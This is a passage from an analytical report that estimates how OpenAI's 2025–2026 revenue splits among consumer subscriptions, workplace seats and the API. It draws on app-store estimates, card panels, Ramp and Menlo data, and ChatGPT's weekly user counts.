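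OpenAI has said that the number of Enterprise seats grew about ninefold in a year, but not how many there are. The next table shows how estimated seat revenue changes with that number. The last three rows are based on the assumption that a million seats are university seats at $3 and any Business seats among the other 7 million cost $27. The last column is the $8.6 billion of annualized business revenue implied by Friar's split, minus each row's estimate.

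| Assumption for 8 million seats | Annual pace of seat revenue | Left for the API and everything else |
|---|---|---|
| All at $25 | $2.4 billion | $6.2 billion |
| All at $30 | $2.9 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Half Business, half Enterprise at $22 | $2.1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Half Business, half Enterprise at $45 | $3.1 billion | $5.5 billion |
| All Enterprise at $51 | $4.3 billion | $4.3 billion |

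The last row is very unlikely. OpenAI had a million business customers in November 2025, counting both organizations with seats and those that only used the API. Seven million seats across a million customers is an average of seven each. The average was higher among customers that bought seats, but many of them must still have been small firms of the kind that buy the Business plan online. The number of business customers has since passed two million, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*.

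### The unexplained remainder

Subtracting seats at ordinary prices leaves about $6 billion, more than three times the $1.8 billion forecast for the API in 2025. That is close to what the API would have earned if it had kept its 2024 share of revenue, but OpenAI forecast only about half that share for 2025. Palazzolo, in *A Peek Behind OpenAI’s Financials; Don’t Underestimate China*, put the API at $1 billion of OpenAI's $3.4 billion in annualized revenue in 2024, or 29%, and the same share of $21.4 billion is $6.3 billion.

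Part of the difference is timing, since the $1.8 billion covers the whole year and the $6 billion is a year-end pace. By the estimates above, direct API sales of nearly $2 billion in 2025 suggest a year-end pace of $3.3 billion to $4 billion. OpenAI's cut of Azure sales adds perhaps $0.5 billion, if it grew in line with total revenue. Together these account for roughly $4 billion of the $6 billion, leaving about $2 billion unexplained.

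The API could have filled the rest only if its growth came very late in the year. If it had started 2025 at the same $1 billion a year and grown steadily to $6 billion, OpenAI would have booked about $2.8 billion from it, around 40% more than the reported direct sales.

This is possible given the token volumes. If volume grew steadily between OpenAI's October and March figures, it was around 9.4 billion tokens a minute at the end of December. At that volume, revenue of $6 billion a year would require an average price of about $1.21 per million tokens. The full-year figures suggest a price of 63 to 95 cents, which would give $3.1 billion to $4.7 billion. The extra $1 billion Altman reported shows that API revenue could jump in a single month, but most of that month was in January.

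Higher seat prices are the other explanation supported by evidence. OpenAI's documents put "ChatGPT Enterprise and B2B" revenue at $2 billion for 2025. The seat counts imply an average of about 4.2 million seats over the year, assuming there were about 1.7 million at the start. That works out to around $40 per seat a month, well above the initial assumption of $25 to $30. At $40, the 8 million seats at year-end would bring in $3.8 billion a year, leaving almost no remainder.

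But $40 a month looks too high for seat fees alone. With a million university seats at $3, the other seats would have to average about $45, even though many customers were on a plan that cost $25 or $30. The B2B figure therefore probably includes something besides seats, most likely SoftBank's $867 million. Without it, the average falls to about $22 a month and the year-end pace of seat revenue falls to about $2.2 billion a year.

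| Annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | If the B2B figure excludes SoftBank | If it includes SoftBank |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions (Friar's 60%) | $12.8 billion | $12.8 billion |
| Workplace seats | $3.8 billion | $2.2 billion |
| API, sold directly | $3.7 billion | $3.7 billion |
| OpenAI's cut of Azure sales | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Unexplained | $0.6 billion | $2.2 billion |
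| Total | $21.4 billion | $21.4 billion |

Rounding in Friar's 40% could account for $0.5 billion, which is most of a $0.6 billion gap but too little to explain a gap of $2.2 billion. Either gap would be about $0.8 billion wider if the consumer estimate used list prices instead of Friar's percentage.

Usage credits probably explain only a little of the gap. To fill a gap of $2 billion, organizations would have had to spend about $21 a month on credits for every seat, nearly doubling the cost of many seats. USC's total bill was about 30% higher than the cost of its basic subscriptions, and extra spending on that scale across all seats would add $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion. But many customers weren't yet paying for usage in 2025. The University of Connecticut paid a set price per seat until July 2026, when OpenAI moved it to a subscription plus credits, according to UConn ITS's *Upcoming Changes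 to ChatGPT Edu Subscriptions* (2026).

Codex use is the best reason to estimate a larger figure. OpenAI said in November 2025 that Codex use had grown tenfold since August, and heavy users could use more than their seats included. The company hasn't disclosed how much of that use organizations paid for with credits.

Large contracts don't help much either, because most of what they cover is already in the table as seats or tokens. They do make seat revenue harder to separate from API revenue. OpenAI offered 10 to 20% off ChatGPT Enterprise to customers who also bought tools like Codex or committed to more API use, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s discount war with Microsoft sparks enterprise shakeup as partners become rivals*. A customer who accepts pays less for seats and more for the API, so OpenAI's total business revenue may hardly change.

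The remaining possibility is that OpenAI defines "enterprise" broadly. Its business share may include custom development, government work or SoftBank's spending, none of which is sold by the seat or the token. SoftBank's spending is large enough to matter, but if Friar's year-end total included it, the $1 billion gap between her annualized figures and the accounts reappears.

The full year is much easier to reconcile than December. If OpenAI began 2025 with about 17.5 million consumer subscribers, as $4.2 billion of consumer revenue implies at the Plus price, it would have averaged about 33 million over the year and earned around $8.3 billion from them at list prices. Adding $2 billion from Enterprise and B2B, nearly $2 billion from direct API sales and $0.3 billion from Microsoft gives $12.6 billion, about $0.5 billion less than the audited total. If SoftBank's payment has to be added separately,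 the sum is about $0.4 billion too high.

If these figures missed a product that OpenAI sold in large amounts all year, they would fall further short of its full-year revenue. The missing revenue therefore probably arrived late, most likely from API sales that grew faster in the last weeks of 2025 than the full-year total suggests, and partly from Enterprise seats and credits. Business customers may also have supplied a little less than 40% of revenue in December. Without a monthly API figure or a definition of "B2B", up to about $2 billion of OpenAI's annualized revenue at year-end can't be assigned to any product.

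## Measurements by outsiders from app stores, card payments and business surveys

Outside firms estimate that people spent $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion in the ChatGPT mobile app in 2025, probably a third or more of what consumers paid OpenAI. No outside firm has published a comparable worldwide total for subscriptions bought on the web, workplace seats or large contracts. The available measurements are a useful check because they come mostly from payments and surveys instead of OpenAI's own statements, but many count customers rather than dollars.

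### Spending in the ChatGPT app

Apple and Google don't publish sales for individual apps, so analytics firms estimate them. Appfigures estimated that users spent $2.8 billion in the ChatGPT app in 2025, up from $527 million in 2024 (Nelson, *ChatGPT Is the Fastest App to Hit $5 Billion on Mobile*). Sensor Tower, a competitor, put the 2025 figure at $3.4 billion in *State of Mobile 2026* (2026). Both estimates cover Apple's App Store and Google Play but exclude subscriptions bought on OpenAI's website, even if the subscriber mostly uses ChatGPT on a phone.

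PYMNTS's *Consumers Spent $2.5 Billion in ChatGPT Mobile App in 2025* reported an earlier Appfigures figure, which dates from December 18 and leaves out the last two weeks of the year. Appfigures also seems to have raised its past estimates since then. The December post implied about $490 million for 2024, 7% less than the firm's current figure for that year.

Both annual totals include the commission that Apple and Google keep. Sensor Tower states this directly. Appfigures says its revenue estimates exclude commission unless it specifies otherwise, but its figures for December 2025 show that its annual total includes it. Ariel put consumer spending that month at $338 million in *ChatGPT Crosses $3 Billion in Mobile Revenue, Cementing AI's Paid Future*, and revenue after store fees at $229 million in *Downloads Down, Revenue Up*. The difference is 32%, close to the stores' usual 30% commission.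 Multiplying Nelson's spending per download for December by that month's downloads gives about $341 million, so the $2.8 billion total must include commission.

OpenAI hasn't said whether it counts the full price of an app-store subscription as revenue or only what it receives after the store's commission. The table shows both possibilities, assuming a 32% commission and consumer revenue of $7.7 billion to $8.7 billion for the year.

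| Estimate for 2025 | Customers paid | Left after commission | Share of consumer revenue if OpenAI books the full price | Share if it books only what it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appfigures | $2.8 billion | $1.9 billion | 32–36% | 22–25% |
| Sensor Tower | $3.4 billion | $2.3 billion | 39–44% | 26–30% |

So most consumer subscription revenue came through the web, whichever estimate and accounting method is right.

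The accounting method also affects the estimate based on subscriber numbers and list prices. Appfigures' December figure works out to $4.1 billion a year, about a third of that estimate. If a third of subscribers paid through an app store and OpenAI booked only 68% of their $20, the average Plus subscriber would bring in about $18 a month, which is too little to fit easily with Friar's 60%. Her figure is easier to explain if OpenAI books the full price, though the mismatch could also arise because the subscriber count is too low.

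App-store spending overstates how fast consumer revenue grew in 2025. It rose more than fivefold, while consumer revenue roughly tripled. If consumers supplied 75% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024, as Friar said that October, the app brought in about a fifth of consumer revenue that year. Much of the app's growth therefore came from a larger share of subscribers paying through app stores.

Ariel also roughly estimated that there were 10 to 12 million paying mobile subscribers, which looks too low. At $20 each, $338 million would come from almost 17 million subscribers, or about 15.5 million if 1% of them had the $200 Pro plan. Ariel may have divided the after-commission figure of $229 million by $20, which gives 11.5 million.

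### Card and receipt panels

Panels of card payments or emailed receipts can include web subscriptions, which app-store estimates miss. But most published panels cover only the United States, which accounted for about 40% of the ChatGPT app's lifetime revenue through 2025, according to Ariel.

Bank and card data suggest that few American households pay for AI. The Bank of America Institute, which studies the bank's customer transactions, found that about 3% did in February 2026, according to Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). PNC Bank's data put the share at about 2%, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens*, which uses credit and debit card data, found that 2.4% to 3.7% of cardholders in income groups below $150,000 were paying in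 early 2026, compared with about 5% above that level.

The sources report similar levels but different growth rates. The number of paying households rose by about 10% in a year according to the Bank of America Institute and by 155% according to PNC, while Consumer Edge found that the paying share of cardholders roughly doubled. The PNC and Consumer Edge figures fit better with OpenAI's subscriber growth, which was well over 100% in 2025.

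The levels are also probably far too low. The US has roughly 130 million households, so 3% is about 4 million households. If Americans accounted for 40% of spending in the ChatGPT app in December, they spent $135 million there alone, enough for more than 6 million subscribers. A likely reason for the gap is that a subscription bought through an iPhone appears on a card statement as a payment to Apple. The data firm YipitData's *10.2% of Canva Subscribers Also Paid for ChatGPT* reports a similar problem with its receipt panel, which undercounts ChatGPT subscriptions billed through app stores.

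Comparisons within one panel are more reliable, because the same omission affects both figures. For example, Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT Pro sales are off to a strong start in 2025* (2025) found that 0.7% of OpenAI's paying customers had Pro at the start of the year and that they accounted for 5.8% of its consumer sales. Those shares fit a $200 plan sold alongside a $20 one, and they make it plausible that Pro had about 1% of subscribers and a tenth of consumer revenue by December.

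Panel data can also be used to compare retention between groups of subscribers. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed about 43,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT on December 31, 2025. Six months later, 72.5% of those who had also been paying for Claude were still subscribed to ChatGPT, compared with 80.4% of the rest. The panel leans slightly toward men and people with upper-middle incomes, and it misses some cancellations, so true retention may be lower. Earnest's card data showed 71% retention after six months, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services*, but that figure is from January 2025. The two companies may also have measured different kinds of subscribers, since YipitData's group included long-standing ones, who are less likely to cancel than new ones.

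Retention of 80.4% over six months means losing about 3.6% of subscribers a month. For a service with 47.5 million subscribers, that is about 1.7 million cancellations a month. OpenAI would have needed about 4 million new subscribers a month to keep growing at its late-2025 pace.

In Europe, spending on ChatGPT appeared to stop growing in 2025. Deutsche Bank analysts found that the value of subscriptions in the UK, Germany, France, Italy and Spain had been flat for four months (Edwards, 2025, *OpenAI's 'flatlining' subs in Europe*). Their data came from payments handled by outside financial institutions, in countries with 15% of ChatGPT's users.

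The European result is compatible with OpenAI's worldwide growth if subscriptions rose faster elsewhere. It may also be partly a measurement problem if the bank's data missed app-store payments. According to *ChatGPT Earned WHAT?* (Ariel, 2025), the app's worldwide revenue after store fees was $187 million in October, up $13 million from September. Before fees, that is about $276 million, 30% more than Appfigures' estimate for April.

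The analysis firm Indagari has data on about 28 million US consumers, including their spending on API tokens, but even a sample that large can show only the direction of spending, not total revenue, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026).

### Ramp's data on business customers

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks how many of its US customers pay for AI. Its sample covers card and bill payments by more than 50,000 businesses, according to Briefly's *Business spending on OpenAI models jumps to a record, new data shows*.

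About 32% of these businesses were paying OpenAI in April 2025 (VentureBeat, *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*, 2026). The share was 35.8% in October (Ramp, *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, 2025), 34.8% in November (Ramp, *Business AI adoption flatlines*, 2025) and a record 36.8% in December (Ramp, *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, 2026). By April 2026 it had fallen to 32.3%, behind Anthropic's 34.4% (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026).

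Ramp can see individual lines on its customers' bills, and it found that both subscriptions and API spending with OpenAI grew in December. This supports the idea that a late increase in business sales produced some of the year-end revenue that can't be assigned to a product, though Ramp didn't publish dollar amounts.

The share of businesses paying OpenAI in Ramp's index rose from 32% in April to 36.8% in December, an increase of about 15%. A company with one ChatGPT seat counts as much in the index as one that spends millions on the API. If business revenue grew steadily between the levels implied by Friar's splits, it nearly tripled over the same months. Most of that growth must have come from customers spending more, or from customers outside Ramp's sample.

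Ramp's customers also seem unusually keen on AI. Ramp found that 46.6% of them paid for an AI product in December, while the US Census Bureau put business use of AI at 18%. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, had argued that the Census question was too narrow, and the 18% came after the bureau broadened it to cover any business function. The gap remains large even though the Census figure can include businesses that use only free tools. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* found in bank data that only 6.5% of small firms that started in 2025 paid for AI in their first month, which is too early to show their eventual spending.

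### Menlo Ventures' API market shares

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates how much businesses spend on model APIs and what share goes to each provider. Its annual report on business AI, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), put OpenAI's share at 27%, down from 50% in 2023. Anthropic had 40% and Google 21%, by the same estimate.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, the company its report ranks first. The report discloses the investment with an asterisk.

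The shares come from a survey of 495 people responsible for AI decisions at US companies, which Menlo ran with an outside research firm in November 2025. Respondents estimated how much of their AI work used each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use and compared the results with publicly reported financial figures. The shares are therefore not direct measurements of spending, and they aren't fully independent of AI companies' disclosures or press reports about them.

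The next table multiplies OpenAI's share by Menlo's estimates of the size of the whole API market. The 2024 share comes from a Menlo report quoted by Willison (2024), and the mid-2025 share comes from *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025). Both market sizes come from Menlo Ventures' summary of that update. The mid-2025 size is presumably an annual pace, since Menlo published it in July.

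| Menlo's estimate | API market | OpenAI's share | Implied spending on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.5 billion | 34% | $1.2 billion |
| Mid-2025 | $8.4 billion | 25% | $2.1 billion |
| 2025 | $12.5 billion | 27% | $3.4 billion |

OpenAI's share fell by a fifth between 2024 and 2025, but the market grew more than threefold, so spending on OpenAI's API still almost tripled. The drop in share is therefore consistent with Altman's report of rapid API growth.

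The $3.4 billion is well above OpenAI's direct API sales of nearly $2 billion, but almost equal to the $3.5 billion that customers spent on its models through OpenAI and Microsoft together. That match may be a coincidence, because Menlo excludes "inference and model serving" by clouds such as Azure from its market total and doesn't say whether this exclusion covers OpenAI models sold through Microsoft.

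Menlo's figures for Anthropic suggest that its market estimate is too high. A 40% share of $12.5 billion is $5.0 billion, which is more than Anthropic's total 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion and about 30% more than the $3.8 billion Anthropic expected from its API. Scaling down Menlo's figure for OpenAI by the same ratio would give about $2.6 billion.

Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring AI applications, ranks the companies very differently from Menlo. Its *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025) covers model use by more than 20,000 organizations on its cloud service, and gives OpenAI 55.3% of use and Anthropic 7.3% in September 2025. But Langfuse measured use instead of spending, so a cheap request to a small model could count as much as an expensive one. Its customers are also developers who chose its tool, so its sample may include less of the coding work to which Menlo mainly attributes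 Anthropic's lead. Menlo estimates that Anthropic has 54% of the coding market and OpenAI 21%.

Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, but its ranking is still a more believable guide to revenue than Langfuse's, because Anthropic's reported API revenue was also higher than OpenAI's. The size of Anthropic's lead is much less certain, since Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners.

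### How far outside data can test the 60/40 split

App-store spending sets a low minimum for OpenAI's consumer revenue. It equals 21% to 26% of the $13.07 billion the company booked in 2025, or 15% to 18% after the stores' commission. For consumer revenue to reach 60% of the total, web subscriptions would have to bring in several billion dollars, an amount the panels can detect but can't measure.

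Menlo's data allow a rough check of Friar's split from the business side. If business customers supplied 36% to 40% of booked revenue, they paid OpenAI $4.7 billion to $5.2 billion. Subtracting Menlo's $3.4 billion for the API leaves $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion for seats and other deals, a little less than the $2 billion in OpenAI's documents for ChatGPT Enterprise and B2B. But if Menlo's figure includes Azure sales, OpenAI recorded only about $2.2 billion of API revenue, and seats and other deals would have to bring in $2.5 billion to $3.0 billion. SoftBank's payment could account for the excess over $2 billion if it isn't already part of the B2B figure. Both results are compatible with Friar's split, but Menlo's estimate could easily be off by a billion dollars, so quite different splits are also possible.

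Large contracts are the biggest gap in these measurements. SoftBank's $867 million equaled almost a third of what Appfigures estimates all customers paid through the ChatGPT app, yet none of these sources would have shown it. Consumer panels leave out corporate spending, and Ramp and Menlo cover only US businesses. Even a large American contract would be hard to find, because big companies often pay by invoice through their own finance systems, outside Ramp's network. Menlo surveys companies on how they divide their AI work, not on what they have agreed to pay. A company that buys OpenAI's models through Azure pays Microsoft, so its payment records may not mention OpenAI.

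## Weekly and daily user counts

OpenAI has disclosed much more about the size of ChatGPT's audience than about its revenue. In her January 18, 2026 post, Friar wrote that weekly and daily active users "continue to produce all-time highs" but gave neither number. OpenAI's other announcements provide a good estimate of the weekly count at the time, but the company doesn't appear to have ever published a worldwide daily count.

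### The published weekly counts

| Date | Weekly active users | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | More than 400 million | An OpenAI spokesperson |
| March 31, 2025 | 500 million | OpenAI, announcing new funding |
| August 4, 2025 | 700 million, expected that week | Nick Turley, who ran the ChatGPT product |
| October 6, 2025 | 800 million | Sam Altman |
| February 27, 2026 | More than 900 million | OpenAI, announcing new funding |
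| August 31, 2026 | More than 1 billion | OpenAI, in a post about advertising |
| September 29, 2026 | 1.2 billion | OpenAI |
| December 2, 2026 | More than 1.2 billion | OpenAI, at a press briefing |

The 2025 figures come from Fortune (2025), OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025), Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) and Bellan's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT has hit 800M weekly active users* (2025). OpenAI still gave the 800 million figure in Davos in January 2026. The last three figures come from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg.

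The table leaves out two less precise statements. In April 2025 Altman suggested that a tenth of the world's people used OpenAI's systems and that the user base had doubled in a few weeks, according to Fortune. A tenth of the world is about 800 million people, which the weekly count didn't reach until October. Altman may have been describing a brief surge after ChatGPT's new image generator went viral, or counting people who used it less than once a week. On July 31, 2026 OpenAI announced more than one billion "active users", but that total also included users of Codex and ChatGPT Work, according to CTV News.

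### Record users and a missed target

ChatGPT's weekly user count can keep setting records even as its growth slows. ChatGPT added about 48 million weekly users a month between the end of March and early October 2025, but only about 21 million a month from then until late February 2026. Monthly growth fell from about 8% to 2.5%. These rates are approximate because most published counts are round numbers given as minimums.

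If growth was steady between October and February, ChatGPT had around 870 million weekly users when Friar wrote her post, which was a record. OpenAI had aimed for one billion by the end of 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). ChatGPT probably ended the year with about 860 million, 14% short of that goal.

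The Information later confirmed the target and reported, citing internal OpenAI data, that ChatGPT was only nearing a billion weekly users in late July 2026. It attributed the slowdown in autumn 2025 to competition and a user backlash against GPT-5, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. When Bloomberg asked Friar about missed targets at the end of April, she did not claim that OpenAI had met them all and called it a young business that was "not perfectly forecastable across every single metric".

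OpenAI still beat its 2025 revenue forecast by about $100 million, despite the shortfall of 140 million users. Most of those users would have used the free version, so they would have added less revenue than might be expected from so many people.

The number of users then rose from about 1 billion at the end of July to 1.2 billion at the end of September. That is roughly 100 million more a month, almost five times the rate of the previous winter. OpenAI may have gained users that quickly, or it may have changed which products or visitors it counts.

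### What counts as a weekly active user

A weekly active user is someone who used the service at least once in seven days. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts a user as active if they sent a message in that time. A person who asks for one recipe counts the same as one who works with ChatGPT all day. The paper's data covers only individual plans and leaves out users under 18, so it may not match the totals OpenAI announces.

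The count also measures accounts and browsers rather than people. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, explained that logged-in users are counted by email address and logged-out users by browser cookie, a small file that identifies a browser to a website. Someone who uses ChatGPT logged in on a phone and logged out on two computers in the same week would therefore count three times. The researchers expected the total to exceed the number of people "somewhat", but gave no estimate of the difference.

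People have been able to use ChatGPT without an account since April 2024, and logged-out users were a minority during the period studied. Counting them makes the paying share look smaller, because subscribers have to log in to use a paid plan. If 100 million of the 900 million weekly users in February 2026 were logged out, the 50 million consumer subscribers would be 6.3% of the remaining users, instead of 5.6% of the total.

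Business users make almost no difference to the total. Turley's figure of 700 million users included the Team, Enterprise and Edu plans, according to Newsio, while Chatterji and colleagues found more than 700 million on consumer plans alone at the end of July 2025. OpenAI had about 5 million paying business users that August, or 0.7% of the total, which is too few to change the rounded figure.

### Daily use and ChatGPT's share of chatbot apps

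The closest substitute for a daily user count is the number of messages sent per day. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a page from a marketing-software vendor, also says that OpenAI reports no global daily user count, and uses message volume instead. According to Chatterji and colleagues, people on consumer plans sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, almost six times as many as a year earlier. But 260 million people sending ten messages each would produce that total, as would 520 million sending five, so we can't use message volume to check Friar's claim of a daily record.

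Outside estimates raise some doubt about it. Apptopia, an app analytics firm, reported in the March brief of its *Gen AI Chatbots* series (2026) that ChatGPT's mobile app had lost daily users for three months in a row worldwide and four in the US. If the data ran through February, the worldwide decline began in December and included the week of Friar's post.

Both could be right. Apptopia's figure covers only the mobile app, so web use may have grown by more than app use fell. Friar also gave no date for the latest daily record, which may have come in late autumn. She had exact data and Apptopia had only estimates, but she was also choosing what to publicize. The weekly record is much better supported, because OpenAI announced 900 million users six weeks later.

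Apptopia also found that ChatGPT's share of daily users among the top seven chatbot apps fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026 in the US, and from 73% to 57% worldwide. Google's Gemini gained the most, reaching about 25% both in the US and worldwide. Apptopia put ChatGPT's US share at 38.7% in March and 38.1% in April, when it reported that the whole US market had shrunk slightly.

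ChatGPT's user count can grow even as its share falls. Blacker (2026), in *Gen AI Chatbots*, put ChatGPT's share at 69.1% in January 2025 and 45.3% a year later, while the market for chatbot apps grew by 152%. If that growth refers to daily users, ChatGPT's own daily users increased by about 65%. Some of the lost share comes from people who use several apps, as about a fifth of AI users do. If ten people use ChatGPT every day and five of them start opening Gemini too, ChatGPT keeps all ten users, but its share drops from 100% to 67%.

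Sensor Tower's estimates of monthly users show a similar pattern. ChatGPT fell below half of the market in 2026 but had 1.1 billion monthly users, compared with 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude, according to The American Bazaar. Such estimates can differ widely from other counts. By late July, PYMNTS was reporting 950 million monthly users for Gemini, over 40% more than Sensor Tower had reported in June.

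The lost share is not good evidence of lost revenue either. ChatGPT's app was losing daily users in the US, its largest market by app spending, during the two months that OpenAI said were on track to be its best ever for new subscribers.

### The share of users who pay

In February 2026, more than 50 million of OpenAI's more than 900 million weekly users, or about 5.6%, were consumer subscribers. OpenAI put the share at "more than 5%", according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months*. The next table compares this with earlier dates.

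| Date | Weekly users | Consumer subscribers | Paying share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Almost 350 million, logged-in only | About 17.5 million | 5.0% |
| July 2025 | 700 million | About 35 million | 5.0% |
| End of 2025 | About 860 million | About 47.5 million | 5.5% |
| February 2026 | More than 900 million | More than 50 million | About 5.6% |

The first user count, for the end of November 2024, is from Chatterji and colleagues. The subscriber numbers for the ends of 2024 and 2025 are the earlier estimates based on revenue and OpenAI's projections. The true shares are probably slightly lower, because some subscribers don't open ChatGPT in a given week.

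About 19 in 20 weekly users therefore brought in no money in 2025, when ChatGPT had no advertising. At the end of that year, consumer subscriptions were bringing in roughly $15 a year per weekly user, based on Friar's split. In August 2026, OpenAI was earning $1 billion a year from ads, or less than a dollar per weekly user.

The share of users who paid stayed close to 5% throughout 2025, so user growth was a fair guide to consumer subscriber growth that year, but it became a worse guide in 2026. At its December briefing, OpenAI announced more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about 8% of weekly users. According to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, that total includes business plans, while the February figure of 50 million did not. If 15 million of the 100 million were workplace seats, the consumer share would be about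 7%, still higher than in February.

The earlier estimate of $240 a year per subscriber in late 2026 would also be too low if the 100 million subscribers Friar cited in November included workplace seats, because consumer revenue would then have come from fewer people.

### Revenue per weekly user

Consumer revenue per weekly user is the share of weekly users who pay multiplied by the average price they pay. If 5% of weekly users pay $20 a month, revenue averages $1 a month per weekly user. The table shows other hypothetical combinations.

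| Weekly users | Paying share | Average monthly price | Monthly revenue per weekly user | Annual pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 5% | $20 | $1.00 | $9.6 billion |
| 900 million | 5% | $20 | $1.00 | $10.8 billion |
| 900 million | 6% | $20 | $1.20 | $13.0 billion |
| 900 million | 10% | $5 | $0.50 | $5.4 billion |
| 1 billion | 4% | $20 | $0.80 | $9.6 billion |

Raising the paying share by one percentage point adds almost twice as much revenue as gaining 100 million users. If the paying share doubled from 5% to 10% but the average price fell to $5, about what ChatGPT Go cost in India, revenue would halve. If only 4% of users had paid, OpenAI would have earned no more with its target of a billion users than it did with 800 million.

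Revenue also depends on where new users live. ChatGPT has grown fastest in Africa and Asia in relative terms, according to OpenAI, and many people there can't easily afford $20 a month. If 100 million people in India started using ChatGPT and 5% of them bought Go at $5 a month, those subscribers would bring in $300 million a year, the same as 125,000 Pro subscribers.

User counts are an even poorer guide to how revenue splits between consumers and businesses. At the end of 2025, organizations supplied about 40% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, but their roughly 8 million seats made up about 1% of weekly users. People who use OpenAI's models through another company's software aren't included in ChatGPT's user count. Between October 2025 and March 2026, API volume grew two and a half times, while the published weekly count rose only from 800 million to 900 million.

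User growth and revenue growth differed even more in 2026. Weekly users grew by about a third between February and the end of September, while annualized revenue doubled and the business share rose to about half.
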